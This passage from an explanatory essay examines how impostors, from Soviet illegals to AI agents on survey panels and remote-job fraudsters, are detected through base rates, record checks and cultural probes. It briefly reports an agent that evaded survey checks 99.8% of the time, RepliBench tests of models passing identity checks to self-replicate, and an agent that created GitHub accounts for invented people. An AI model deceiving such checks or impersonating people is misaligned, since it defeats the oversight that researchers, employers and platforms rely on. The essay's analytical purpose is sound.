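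Even the MTurk figure may include few language-model agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three AI chatbots the team tested on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flags had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots.

Another research team, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. These failure rates are not base rates, since they include false alarms and leave out agents that passed. A simple correction is:

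base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If the tests caught every agent, the corrected range would be about 4% to 40%. If they caught only 90% of them, the top would rise to about 44%. But the correction assumes that people at home fail as rarely as people who took the test in person. If bored or distracted people fail 6% of the time, the platform with the fewest failures might have no agents.

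Researchers have mistaken careless people for bots before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* covers criticism of an MTurk study in which researchers assumed that failed attention checks meant bots and used the platform's raw data without basic quality checks.

The survey company Conjointly tried to allow for this uncertainty by starting from several base rates. *Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company gave 200 American panel members puzzles that humans usually solve and language models usually fail. One was an altered version of a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. In the altered version, the lines really did differ. Models failed 94% of the time, apparently because they recognised the illusion and gave the familiar answer, while 93%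 of humans got it right.

The likelihood ratio for that one puzzle is therefore about 13. If 5% of the panel were bots, a panelist who failed it would have a 41% chance of being a bot. If 25% were bots, the chance would be 82%. The company combined the results from all its puzzles and counted anyone above 50% as a suspect. It found eight suspects when it assumed 5% of the panel were bots and sixteen when it assumed 25%.

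Some of the suspects had rushed through the survey. Gasior took this as a sign of an impatient human and put the remaining possible bots at no more than 2–3% of the sample. The published counts leave four people, or 2%, under the lowest assumption, but ten people, or 5%, under the highest, which is above Gasior's limit. The company had removed 109 respondents through its usual quality checks before the analysis, so, like the school in Wandsworth, it was measuring a population that had already been filtered once.

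Together, these studies make a base rate between zero and about 5% a reasonable estimate for a well-run survey panel in early 2026. The worst platforms may have had far higher rates. These figures can go out of date quickly, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### People who use AI for help

Higher estimates often count real people who get help from a chatbot. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) looked for participants who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answers. This method can catch a person who copies from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether an agent was running the whole session.

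Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and took surveys on Prolific. They matched the histories to 712,930 survey submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once, but they had done so in only 1% of their submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

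A platform deciding which accounts to ban might start from the share of workers, while a researcher deciding how many answers to distrust should start from the share of submissions. Neither figure is the share of autonomous agents. The 1% could be too low, because most of the 408 also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

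Asking people directly gave a lower figure than the histories did. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues asked some outright whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. Adding the statement about AI to a list raised the average count by an amount that implied that 14% had used it. The difference between 11% and 14% was not statistically significant. The 68% comes from heavier users of ChatGPT, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the 2,500 were lying.

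### Whether an agent can pass and whether anyone sends one

An agent's ability to pass a check is not evidence that many agents are passing it. Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. That figure measures how often the checks missed Westwood's agent, and it would be the same if no other agent existed.

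Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey undetected is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where an agent must build an account history and avoid patterns that link it to other accounts. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, but the argument is sound. It does not show how many agents are on such panels now. If existing checks miss nearly all of the best agents, a low number of detections is weak evidence that such agents are rare.

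Another way to estimate the odds is to look at incentives. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) compares surveys that anyone can join with Pew's own panel, whose members are selected at random from home addresses. In its example, somebody with five AI accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month on open surveys, while a member of Pew's panel could make about $22. The example leaves out the operator's costs. The same scheme would lose money with the most expensive agent that Rilla and colleagues ran, but not with their cheapest. Pew has an interest in recommending its own method, but a fraudster would surely choose the open survey.

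The survey figures should not be applied to job applications, dating sites or university enrolment, where the rewards and the difficulty of getting in are different. An employer could instead choose 200 applicants at random and investigate each one thoroughly, including those who look normal. If all 200 were genuine, the proportion of impostors among applicants would probably be below 1.5%. That limit holds only if the investigation would have recognised an impostor, and a thorough investigation at Wandsworth failed to expose the two Norwegians.

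## Checking a claimed past against records

The examiners at Wandsworth could not ask a town hall in occupied Norway whether a man had been born there. In peacetime, an investigator can usually check a birthplace this way, because the records exist and the office that holds them can be reached.

Nearly every identity document rests on an older one. A passport office accepts a birth certificate, and a bank accepts the passport. If the birth certificate is false, every later document can be authentic without proving who the holder is. Investigators therefore start with the earliest record and ask who vouched for it. They then look for the traces that a real life leaves between birth and the present, such as school registers, and finally speak to people whom the claimant did not choose. Sergey Cherkasov passed several checks that started with his newest papers instead.

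### A genuine passport and a childless mother

In the spring of 2022 Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, flew to the Netherlands posing as Victor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian with an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), warned the immigration authorities, who refused him entry and put him on the first flight back. The CIA alerted Brazil's Federal Police. According to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2025, the police had only hours to prepare and too little evidence to arrest him at the airport. They watched him at a São Paulo hotel until they had a warrant to arrest him for using fraudulent documents.

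Even that charge looked doubtful at first. Cherkasov had a genuine Brazilian passport, voter registration card and certificate of military service, and he insisted that he was Brazilian. Other institutions had already accepted him. An FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice quotes a 2018 message in which he described his interview for an American student visa. The official looked at his previous visa and another certificate, asked who was paying, and approved him. Cherkasov told his handlers that getting a tourist visa first had been a good decision. He then earned a degree at Johns Hopkins University, and in March 2022 he reported that he had passed the court's security checks.

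The birth certificate was the weak point in Cherkasov's cover. A Brazilian office had issued it in October 2009, more than seven months before he first entered the country on his Russian passport. It gave Victor Muller Ferreira's date of birth as 4 April 1989 and named a real Brazilian woman as his mother. Her death certificate listed no children, and a close relative who had known her well had never heard of any. The police could not find the father or any supporting record of the birth, and the hospital that Cherkasov named no longer existed. They concluded that Ferreira had never existed.

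The New York Times reported that the mother died four years after the supposed birth, while the FBI affidavit dates her death certificate to March 2010. Both accounts could be right if the certificate was a later copy.

It is still unclear who vouched for the birth. Many countries ask for confirmation from a hospital or doctor, but Brazil makes an exception for rural births, which officials will register if someone declares before two witnesses that at least one parent is Brazilian. A false declaration or a corrupt clerk would explain the certificates. NDTV's *Russian Spy Agency Might Have Planted Brazilian Birth Records 30 Years Ago* (2025), citing a later New York Times report, describes a stranger possibility. A forensic examination in April 2025 found normal ink and no tampering in the registers, so investigators suspected that Soviet officers had planted the entries decades earlier for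 future illegals. This is unproven, but if it is true, the entries were as old as they looked, and only asking the family could have exposed them.

Cherkasov's legend explained the missing years. A five-page summary of it, which police found on his hard drive, described a childhood with an aunt and an absent father. According to the summary, he had forgotten his Portuguese and arrived in Rio in August 2010 to meet his father and reclaim his citizenship. Real children of emigrants have similar histories, so a gap in Brazilian records would not have proved on its own that he was lying. An investigator would have had to ask where he lived during the gap and then check there.

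He could also supply people to confirm his story. In 2017 a former travel agent wrote to a Canadian university that Ferreira had worked for the agency for almost three years. The FBI found that this person had moved to a job at the Russian consulate and had sent Cherkasov more than $21,000, regularly acting on a consular official's instructions. A university that telephoned the referee would probably have heard only praise. Cherkasov also cultivated a Brazilian who certified documents for a living. He owed fines for not voting for five years, a small sign that he had not been living as a citizen, since voting is compulsory in Brazil. She cleared the fines for him, among other favours.

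In May 2022, after Brazil sent it the prisoner's fingerprints, the Russian consulate confirmed that he was Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian citizen. A court sentenced him to fifteen years for fraud, later reduced to five. The records had disproved his Brazilian identity but could not show what he had used it for. Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026) notes that the authorities failed to prove at trial that he had spied on anyone in Brazil. Cherkasov admits posing as a Brazilian but has always denied being a spy, according to Prazeres (2026), in *Governo Lula abre caminho para expulsão de suposto espião russo*. In July 2026 Brazil ordered his expulsion, to take effect when his sentence ends or a court releases him. By the end of November Russia was negotiating to exchange him for a Brazilian footballer in a Russian prison.

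### Operation East

If one officer could get genuine papers for a man who had never existed, others could too. The Federal Police began looking for people they called ghosts, who had a legitimate birth certificate but showed no sign of having lived in Brazil until they appeared as adults and rapidly collected identity documents. Most Brazilians collect those documents over a lifetime, as the reporter Jane Bradley explained in WUWF's *Russia sent novice spies to Brazil. Then Brazil exposed them*.

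The search, called Operation East, covered millions of birth records, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. Investigators used software for some of the work and did much of the rest by hand, because many Brazilian databases are not connected.

One of the first names to come up was Gerhard Daniel Campos Wittich. His birth certificate recorded that he was born in Rio in 1986, but he seemed to have no history before 2015. He ran a successful 3D printing company in Rio and said his slight accent came from a childhood in Austria. The Brazilian girlfriend he lived with suspected nothing, and his friends saw the significance of some odd habits only in hindsight. Investigators found that the mother on the certificate was dead and had never had a child by that name, and they could not find the father. By late December 2022 they were almost certain that Wittich, whose real name was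 Artem Shmyrev, was a Russian officer.

The family enquiries were essential because the pattern must also fit some innocent people. An emigrant's son who comes back at twenty-five and applies for all his documents at once would look much like Shmyrev on paper, but his relatives would remember him. The police have not published their number of false matches. Brazil has about 200 million inhabitants, so if a search wrongly matched one person in a million, it would return about 200 genuine Brazilians along with nine spies, and only about 4% of the matches would be spies.

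The nine identifications came from foreign help as well as the record search. The United States, Israel, the Netherlands, Uruguay and other countries provided intelligence, and foreign services compared the Brazilian findings with their own files on Russian officers, which in some cases supplied a real name.

| Officer | Brazilian identity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Cherkasov | Victor Muller Ferreira | Arrested in Brazil in April 2022 after the CIA's tip |
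| Mikhail Mikushin | José de Assis Giammaria | Arrested in Norway later in 2022 |
| Artem Shmyrev | Gerhard Daniel Campos Wittich | Left days before police established his identity |
| Vladimir Danilov and Yekaterina Danilova | Manuel and Adriana Pereira | Moved to Portugal in 2018 and vanished |
| Aleksandr Utekhin | Eric Lopes | Gone when police reached his jewellery shops |
| Roman Koval and Irina Antonova | Federico Gonzalez Rodriguez and Maria Isabel Moresco Garcia | Flew to Uruguay in 2023 |
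| Olga Tyutereva | Maria Luisa Dominguez Cardozo | Last known to be in Namibia |

Brazil arrested only one of the nine, the man the CIA had told it about. The Danilovs had left four years before the search began. Shmyrev held a return ticket for 2 February 2023 and had left $12,000 in his safe, so he apparently meant to come back, but he never did. It is not clear why he and the others stayed away. Their superiors may have decided the work was too dangerous after Russia invaded Ukraine.

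Brazil had nobody left to arrest, so it tried to stop the officers from working abroad again. In the autumn of 2024 it asked Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate their photographs, fingerprints and cover names to all 196 member countries. Brazil described them as suspects in a document fraud case, since Interpol does not handle espionage. The fingerprints could identify Shmyrev even if a Russian service gave him another name.

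Brazil may have done better than the FBI's card searches of the 1960s partly because there was more to find. Russia had repeatedly used the same weakness in the birth registers, so one solved case helped with the rest. Reporter Michael Schwirtz told Rogin and Zahn of PBS News that the programme was meant to launder identities, so that a later background check would find only a Brazilian. That protected a Russian spy at a European border, but gave much less protection from a Brazilian policeman who could visit the supposed mother's family.

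West Germany had run a comparable search in the 1970s. Its domestic security service went through local residence registers for people whose histories resembled those of known East German illegals, such as single adults who had arrived from abroad under the name of a real emigrant. Arrests followed, and East Germany called other officers home. The registers suited this kind of search because residents had to report each change of address. The United States has never had such a register.

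### Gordon Lonsdale's father

Missing records were much harder to interpret in the case of Gordon Lonsdale, a supposed Canadian businessman in London who was really Konon Molody of the KGB. According to MI5's *Portland spy ring*, the case began when information from a Polish defector exposed Harry Houghton, a clerk at a British naval research establishment. MI5 followed Houghton to a meeting with Lonsdale, then looked in Lonsdale's safe deposit box and found cipher pads hidden in a cigarette lighter.

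The Royal Canadian Mounted Police tried to reconstruct his life. Global News' *‘A very capable spy’* (2020), based on Trevor Barnes's book about the case, reports that they found a birth in Cobalt, Ontario, in 1924, a Vancouver driving licence from 1954, and a passport application from 1955. Hardly anyone remembered him, which the MI5 officer in charge thought was perhaps the most revealing evidence that he was an illegal.

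The gap in Gordon Lonsdale's Canadian records was weaker evidence of a false identity than it seemed. The real Lonsdale had left Canada as a child when his mother took him to the Soviet Union, where the KGB acquired his papers after he died young. Had he lived and returned at thirty, his records would have had much the same gap. The gap showed that the man using his name had not grown up in Canada, which was also true of the real Lonsdale.

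The Mounted Police traced the real Lonsdale's father in northern Ontario, and on 16 January 1961 they reported his statement that his son had been circumcised. A doctor in London examined Molody on 30 January and found that he had not been. MI5 had already arrested Molody and had plenty of evidence of espionage, but it still wanted proof that he was an impostor. The father's statement was useful because Molody had not chosen him as a witness, could not have briefed him, and could not change whether the son had been circumcised.

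The Lonsdale and Ferreira identities needed different checks. Global News also describes Ian and Laurie Lambert, a couple whom Canada's security service caught in Toronto in 1996. They had taken the names of two Canadians who died as infants. Comparing birth and death records might have exposed them, but it would have missed Ferreira, who had no death to record, and probably Lonsdale, because the real Lonsdale had died abroad.

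### The priest who had founded the church

In August 2005, lawyers for a woman called Maria Adela Kuhfeldt Rivera applied to add her to Peru's national register of citizens. The Insider's *Gentlemen prefer brunettes*, a joint investigation with Bellingcat and two other publications, reconstructs the application. The lawyers presented a birth certificate from the port of Callao, dated 1 September 1978. The registry wanted more evidence, so they added a certificate showing that a local parish had baptised her two weeks after her birth.

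The registry wrote to the parish priest, who could answer without checking any records because he had founded the church in 1987, nine years after the supposed baptism. Peru's justice ministry sent the case to prosecutors and later published the finding on a website that few people visited.

The check was close to perfect, but it only kept her out of Peru's register. The GRU gave its officer, Olga Kolobova, a Russian passport with the same name and date of birth. As Maria Adela, she now claimed that her Peruvian mother had brought her to the Moscow Olympics in 1980 and left her with a Soviet family. She lived in Europe for about ten years, got a French student visa, opened a jewellery boutique in Naples, and became secretary of a charity club that NATO officers had founded. One American naval officer found her childhood story unconvincing, but nobody seems to have asked Peru about her.

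A different set of records exposed her. In September 2018 The Insider and Bellingcat reported that GRU officers travelled on passports with consecutive numbers. Maria Adela's passport number was very close to those in the article, and she flew from Naples to Moscow the next day. Late in 2021 the investigators noticed that the holder of one such passport was missing from every Russian database they could search. They compared her photographs with an old passport picture of Kolobova and got an inconclusive similarity score of below 35%, but a driving licence photograph from 2021 gave a convincing match.

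European officials could have used the Peruvian finding only if they had access to it. Similarly, if an organisation rejects an impostor without telling anyone else, other organisations can't use what it found. An AI impostor can apply elsewhere under the same name within minutes, while the GRU needed some months to issue a new passport.

### Writers and students with no past

Some editors have already used a similar method to check suspicious contributors. In August 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets, including Wired and Business Insider, had taken down articles by the freelance writer Margaux Blanchard. The investigation started after Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi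 could find no evidence that the town existed. Press Gazette then searched for people named in Blanchard's published work and could not find several of them, including a Chicago wedding officiant quoted in Wired.

Wired's own doubts had begun when Blanchard could not provide the details that its payment system required. The magazine later said that it had run her article through two commercial AI detectors, and that both had rated the text as probably human. Although nobody had designed the payment form to catch impostors, it was a better test than the detectors because it required a link to a bank or tax record, which an invented writer did not have.

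Blanchard's earlier publications probably made her more credible, much as Cherkasov's first visa helped him get the second. An editor who searched for her name would have found real articles on well-known websites, but these showed only that other editors had accepted her. The people quoted in the articles were a more independent source, because if a reporter had invented a Chicago officiant, couples there would not remember that person.

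It is unclear whether Blanchard was an AI agent or a person who used a chatbot to write under a false name. The record check would give the same result in either case. It could also wrongly discredit a real beginner who has published little, or someone who uses a pen name for safety. An editor can reduce that risk by asking for evidence of the reporting, such as interview recordings and sources' contact details, before drawing conclusions from a thin biography.

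Colleges face far more suspicious applicants. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that California's colleges had received 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to about 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. At least $11.1 million in student aid from those enrolments could not be recovered. Aid often arrives only after a course has begun, so some of the fake students stayed enrolled by handing in coursework from a chatbot. These figures cover suspected fraud of all kinds and don't separate out what an agent carried out alone.

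That month the US Department of Education said it had found nearly 150,000 suspect identities in current student aid applications. For the summer term, it told colleges to make some first-time applicants show government identification in person or on a live video call. It expected the rule to affect about 125,000 people.

Applicants for American student aid need a Social Security number that matches government records, so an invented name is of limited use. Many of the fraudsters used the names of real people instead. The Associated Press interviewed victims who had discovered loans in their names for colleges they had never attended. In those cases, the school records and date of birth might check out even though the applicant was not the person in the records.

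### Agents at the bank and the cloud provider

Banks must verify customers' identities before opening accounts, a duty known as "know your customer". An online bank typically checks the applicant's details against official or credit records, examines a photograph of an identity document, and compares the portrait on it with a live image of the applicant. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, often ask for much less. A working payment card and a telephone number may be enough for a small account, since the provider mainly wants to be paid.

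Researchers test agents on these checks because an agent that could open accounts unaided could also buy computing power and run copies of itself. *RepliBench*, a set of such tests published in April 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, had 65 tasks in 20 groups. It used simulated services where real ones would have been unsafe or illegal. The models could already rent machines from a cloud provider, but they struggled with identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts, and in nine groups on the hardest version of each task.

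In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks, including passing identity checks for financial services. The institute thought that models still could not complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Newer models are much more capable, so these results are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do at the end of 2026.

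The institute's incident of July 2026 is limited evidence here because its agent created accounts for several invented people on GitHub, which does not ask users to prove who they are. A bank would have required an identity document and an image of the applicant's face. The agent would then have had to forge them, use someone else's, or find a person willing to help.

Forgery has become easier. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned banks that reports of AI-generated or altered identity documents and faces had risen since 2023. A picture of a document is weak evidence because the bank sees only what the applicant sends. An independent query to the office that issued the document is stronger. A forger can produce a convincing certificate for Victor Muller Ferreira, but the query will find a match only if the register also has an entry for him. Russia had such an entry,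 which is why Cherkasov's papers passed so many inspections. Few criminals could plan that far ahead, and most would find it easier to use a living person's records.

### When the records belong to a real person

North Korea has used living people's records on a large scale. It sends skilled computer workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs under false names and earn money for the government. These workers are human, and many do real programming work, but AI now does a growing part of their jobs. Their case shows how background checks perform when the employer never sees the worker.

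In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to recognise cyberattacks, described how it had hired an impostor. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. The company held four video interviews, in which his face matched the photograph, and ran a background check, which came back clean. He was exposed on 15 July, when his new work laptop began loading malicious software. The background check had come back clean because the stolen identity belonged to someone with an unremarkable past, and it could not show that this person knew nothing about the job.

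In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops running at her house so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million.

Language models have lowered the skill required for this kind of fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to prepare for interviews and then to do the jobs they obtained, some at large American technology companies. Some of the workers seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message in English without Claude. Replacing such a worker with an AI agent would not change anything a background check examines, because the name and education would still belong to a real person.

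The main limit of checking records is that they can show that a named person exists and has the claimed history, but can't by themselves show that the applicant is that person. If an impostor uses a real person's identity, the check will flag the impostor about as often as it would flag the real person. The hit rate for such impostors is then about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the result gives almost no evidence of whether the applicant is the real person or an impostor using their identity.

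A check can therefore catch fewer impostors without any change in how it works. Suppose it catches 90% of invented identities and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 60 of every 100 impostors use invented identities and the rest use real ones, it will catch about 54 of them. If operators learn that invented identities are usually caught and only 10 in 100 impostors still use them, it will catch about 10. An employer who looked only at the number of rejections might conclude that fraud was falling.

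Intelligence services knew the advantage of giving an agent a living person's identity. The Local (2009), citing a newspaper report on the archive of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, describes dozens of Stasi agents who held passports in the names of living West Germans. Most of those West Germans still didn't know when the article appeared. A search for identities with no real life behind them would have found nothing wrong, since each belonged to someone with a childhood and a family. But a policeman who visited the real person could have discovered that two people were using the same name.

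An employer can similarly detect a stolen identity by contacting its real owner through an address or phone number that the applicant did not supply. This would probably have stopped KnowBe4's applicant, if the company had found the right American and he had answered. It also intrudes on people who never applied for the job, so it makes more sense as a second check on suspicious cases than as a routine step.

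Checking records fails when the real person has agreed to help. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent online identities. They said he managed as many as 871. In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty to lending their own identities to remote workers overseas. They kept the employers' laptops at home, and two of them took drug tests on the workers' behalf. An AI agent can't take a drug test, but the person whose identity it borrowed could take the test for it. A cryptographic credential would have the same weakness if its owner lent it out.

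Reused identities could still give some of these arrangements away. Chapman's 68 identities served 309 companies, an average of between four and five each. Each employer sees one worker with a good record, but a payroll company or tax office that compared employers' records might find the same person working full-time at several of them. However, some people legitimately hold two jobs, and privacy law may prevent the comparison. The comparison would also miss a front person whose name is used at only one employer.

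## Asking what only an insider would know

KnowBe4's background check did not establish that the man on the video call was the man in the records. An interviewer can try to find out by asking about the life the records describe. Someone who went to school in Ohio should remember things about it that a person using his name would not know.

A question that only an insider would know how to answer is a cultural probe. The best-known example is in the Book of Judges, where the men of Gilead held the fords of the Jordan and told each fugitive to say "shibboleth". Their enemies from Ephraim said "sibboleth". The probe was good because a Gileadite could say the word without thinking and would rarely get it wrong, while an Ephraimite had no time to learn a new sound at the riverbank.

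Genuine people may also fail a hard question, so difficulty alone doesn't make a question useful. If 40% of impostors and 10% of genuine people get a question wrong, a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of only 4. Asking more questions helps: with eight like that and a pass mark of six, about 68% of impostors would fail, compared with 4% of genuine people, raising the likelihood ratio to 18. Even then, if only 0.5% of the people tested were impostors, someone who failed would have about an 8% chance of being one.

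The calculation also assumes that wrong answers are independent. But someone who ignores sport will miss every question about baseball, so eight baseball questions may be little better than one.

### A glass of cider in Lydd

In September 1940, four Abwehr agents landed at night on the south-east coast of England. According to the MI5 papers that Bauer (2019) transcribes in *KV 2/1699*, they worked in pairs and had £60 for expenses and about ten days' food. They had no contact in England because they expected the German army to arrive within two weeks.

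Only one of them, a 24-year-old Dutchman called Karl Meier, spoke fluent English. Within hours of landing, he went into a pub in Lydd, in Kent, and asked for cider. Any regular customer knew that pubs could not legally serve alcohol so early in the day. According to True Crime Library, the landlady told him to wait until ten o'clock and suggested that he look at the church in the meantime. He was arrested when he came back.

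Military Wiki's *Karl Heinrich Meier* quotes a 2011 newspaper article with more colourful details. The landlady's nephew said that Meier ordered a discontinued brand, could not understand the price of "one and a tanner" (one shilling and sixpence), and held out his money for her to take. The nephew was 73, so he was a small child in 1940, and the article dates the visit to October, weeks after Meier's capture. The cider and the early hour appear in both versions, which makes them more reliable than the slang. The National Archives' *Jose WALDBERG and others*, the catalogue entry for an MI5 file on the case, confirms that three of the four men were executed.

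The landlady was not trying to test Meier. He didn't know a rule so ordinary that whoever briefed him had probably not thought to mention it. She also lived on a coast where people expected an invasion, so it made sense to report a small oddity. A genuine refugee who made the same mistake could probably have explained it to the police.

Meier was far less prepared than the Soviet illegals, though, and his companions looked suspicious even without a cultural test. A soldier spotted one who had binoculars and a spare pair of shoes hanging round his neck.

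### Checkpoints in the Ardennes

American soldiers tried asking such questions in December 1944, when Germany attacked through the Ardennes, a forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg. Otto Skorzeny, an SS officer, sent small teams behind American lines in captured uniforms to misdirect traffic and spread rumours. He had found only about ten men who spoke English well and knew American slang. Once the Americans learned of the teams, sentries began asking travellers about state capitals, baseball and film stars.

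General Omar Bradley, who commanded an American army group, described three of these encounters in his memoir *A Soldier's Story* (1951). One sentry asked for the capital of Illinois and rejected the correct answer, Springfield, because he thought it was Chicago. Another asked where a guard stands in an American football line, which Bradley knew. A third asked for the name of the film star Betty Grable's husband. Bradley didn't know, but the sentry, pleased to have stumped a general, let him through anyway. The sentry had probably learned more from how Bradley responded than from his not knowing the answer.

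Brigadier General Bruce Clarke placed the Chicago Cubs in the wrong baseball league, so military police held him as a suspected German while he was supposed to be directing the defence of St Vith. A nervous military policeman reportedly killed two American soldiers in the same week.

Mistakes like these were very likely because so few of the soldiers were disguised Germans. Suppose there were 50 disguised Germans among 250,000 Americans, and the questions caught every German while 99% of Americans passed. The sentries would still wrongly suspect 2,500 Americans, or fifty for each German.

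At a checkpoint near Aywaille on 17 December, three of Skorzeny's men gave themselves away because they did not know the password. A password is a better test than a question about baseball because the army can tell it to every soldier and change it the next day, and having lived in Chicago would not help a German guess it. A genuine soldier who has lost contact with his unit can still fail the test.

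### What an accent gives away

A sentry who asks about baseball also hears the speaker's accent, and people are very good at noticing a foreign one. In experiments published in 1984, the linguist James Flege found that Americans could often detect a French speaker from the first 30 milliseconds of the word "two".

Listeners are much worse at working out where a fellow native speaker comes from. In a 2004 study by Cynthia Clopper and David Pisoni, students in Indiana matched American speakers to the right one of six regions only about 30% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Familiarity with the accent helps. Some governments use recordings to check where asylum seekers come from, and Paul Foulkes and Kim Wilson found in 2011 that Ghanaians were better than trained linguists at recognising Ghanaian English.

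An accent is good evidence that someone learned the language elsewhere, but poor evidence about whether they grew up in a particular town. It also doesn't show that the speaker is lying, which is why Jack Barsky's accent did not expose him. Accents can't help detect an AI agent that only writes.

### Language models as outsiders

A language model has never lived in England either, but its second-hand knowledge might be enough to pass a test that Meier failed. Researchers measure this knowledge with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers.

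*Macaron* (2026) contains human-written reasoning questions about different cultures, in the local languages. *MSQA* (2026) asks for short cultural facts, also in the original languages. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) uses riddles from many communities, and *BrainBench* (2026) tests everyday common sense. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) asks about individual American counties, with questions drawn from local news, Reddit forums and the census.

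| Benchmark | Gemini models | GPT models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Macaron*, range across cultures | 79–97% (3 Flash) | – | 67–94% (Opus 4.5) |
| *CulturalRiddles* | 79% (3.1 Pro) | 76% (GPT-5.5) | 66% (Opus 4.7) |
| *MSQA*, score out of 100 | 69 (3.1 Pro) | 56 (GPT-5.5) | 53 (Opus 4.6) |
| *BrainBench* | – | 71% (GPT-5.4) | 74–80% (four models) |
| Gao and colleagues, non-numerical questions, no web search | 53% (2.5 Pro) | 47% (GPT-4.1) | 44% (Sonnet 3.7) |

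Newer models have come out since these tests, so the scores are best treated as minimums. Even at those scores, an examiner who asks one question about one country will usually get a good answer.

Models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored no more than 10% on the riddles. A riddle might therefore stop someone running thousands of agents on an ordinary computer but miss an operator who pays for the best model.

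Models' knowledge also varies between languages. Across languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from 53 to 80 on *MSQA*, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 11 to 69. Questions about history, symbols and social norms were harder for most models than questions about beliefs.

Questions about manners are less promising. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' views of everyday behaviour with those of people in many societies. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with people's views within a society averaged between 0.76 and 0.91 depending on the region, where 1 would be perfect agreement. As the title suggests, the models are weaker on how societies differ, so an examiner would do better to ask about a custom that sets a place apart from its neighbours.

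Letting a model search the web does not reliably improve its answers. Search lowered GPT-5.5's score on the riddles by about 12 percentage points. On the county questions that did not ask for a number, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 53% to 57% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47% to 36%. Gao and colleagues deliberately included facts that are hard to find online, such as matters residents discuss only in a local forum.

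Their numerical questions were far harder, and no model got more than 15.5% right. But the answers were figures such as a county's median household income, and a model had to come within 2% of the true figure to be marked correct. Hardly any residents of the county could do that, so a wrong answer would not help an examiner identify an AI.

Model scores need a human comparison for the same reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 21% of the riddles. If members of the community missed 5%, the model would be about four times as likely as a member to give a wrong answer, but if they missed 20%, a wrong answer would be almost no evidence that the speaker was a model.

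In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested some people and also gave quiz questions to 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models did well on history and geography and worse on music, films and celebrities. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got at a market.

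Five French speakers then answered questions on the models' six easiest and six hardest topics. The models did better than the people on the easy topics but worse on the hard ones. The people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while on the hard topics the models did little better than guessing even on the beginners' questions. An examiner could look for that pattern by asking both an easy and an expert question on the same subject. However, five people are a very small sample, and the study left out the strongest commercial models. Two of the smaller models also improved when they could search the web.

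A cultural probe is also a flawed test for AI because it checks whether someone belongs to a group, not whether they are human. The Association for Psychological Science reports that psychologist Leib Litman traced many apparent survey bots to people abroad who spoke little English. A question about American childhoods would catch those people, who were lying about where they lived. But it would also catch immigrants who were telling the truth, and a good language model might well pass.

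### Knowing too much

A reversed probe looks for more knowledge or skill than the claimed person should have. Barsky's story of a life on a farm, for instance, was hard to reconcile with his education. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can write computer code and translate Mandarin no matter which character they play. Survey researchers call such tasks "reverse shibboleths".

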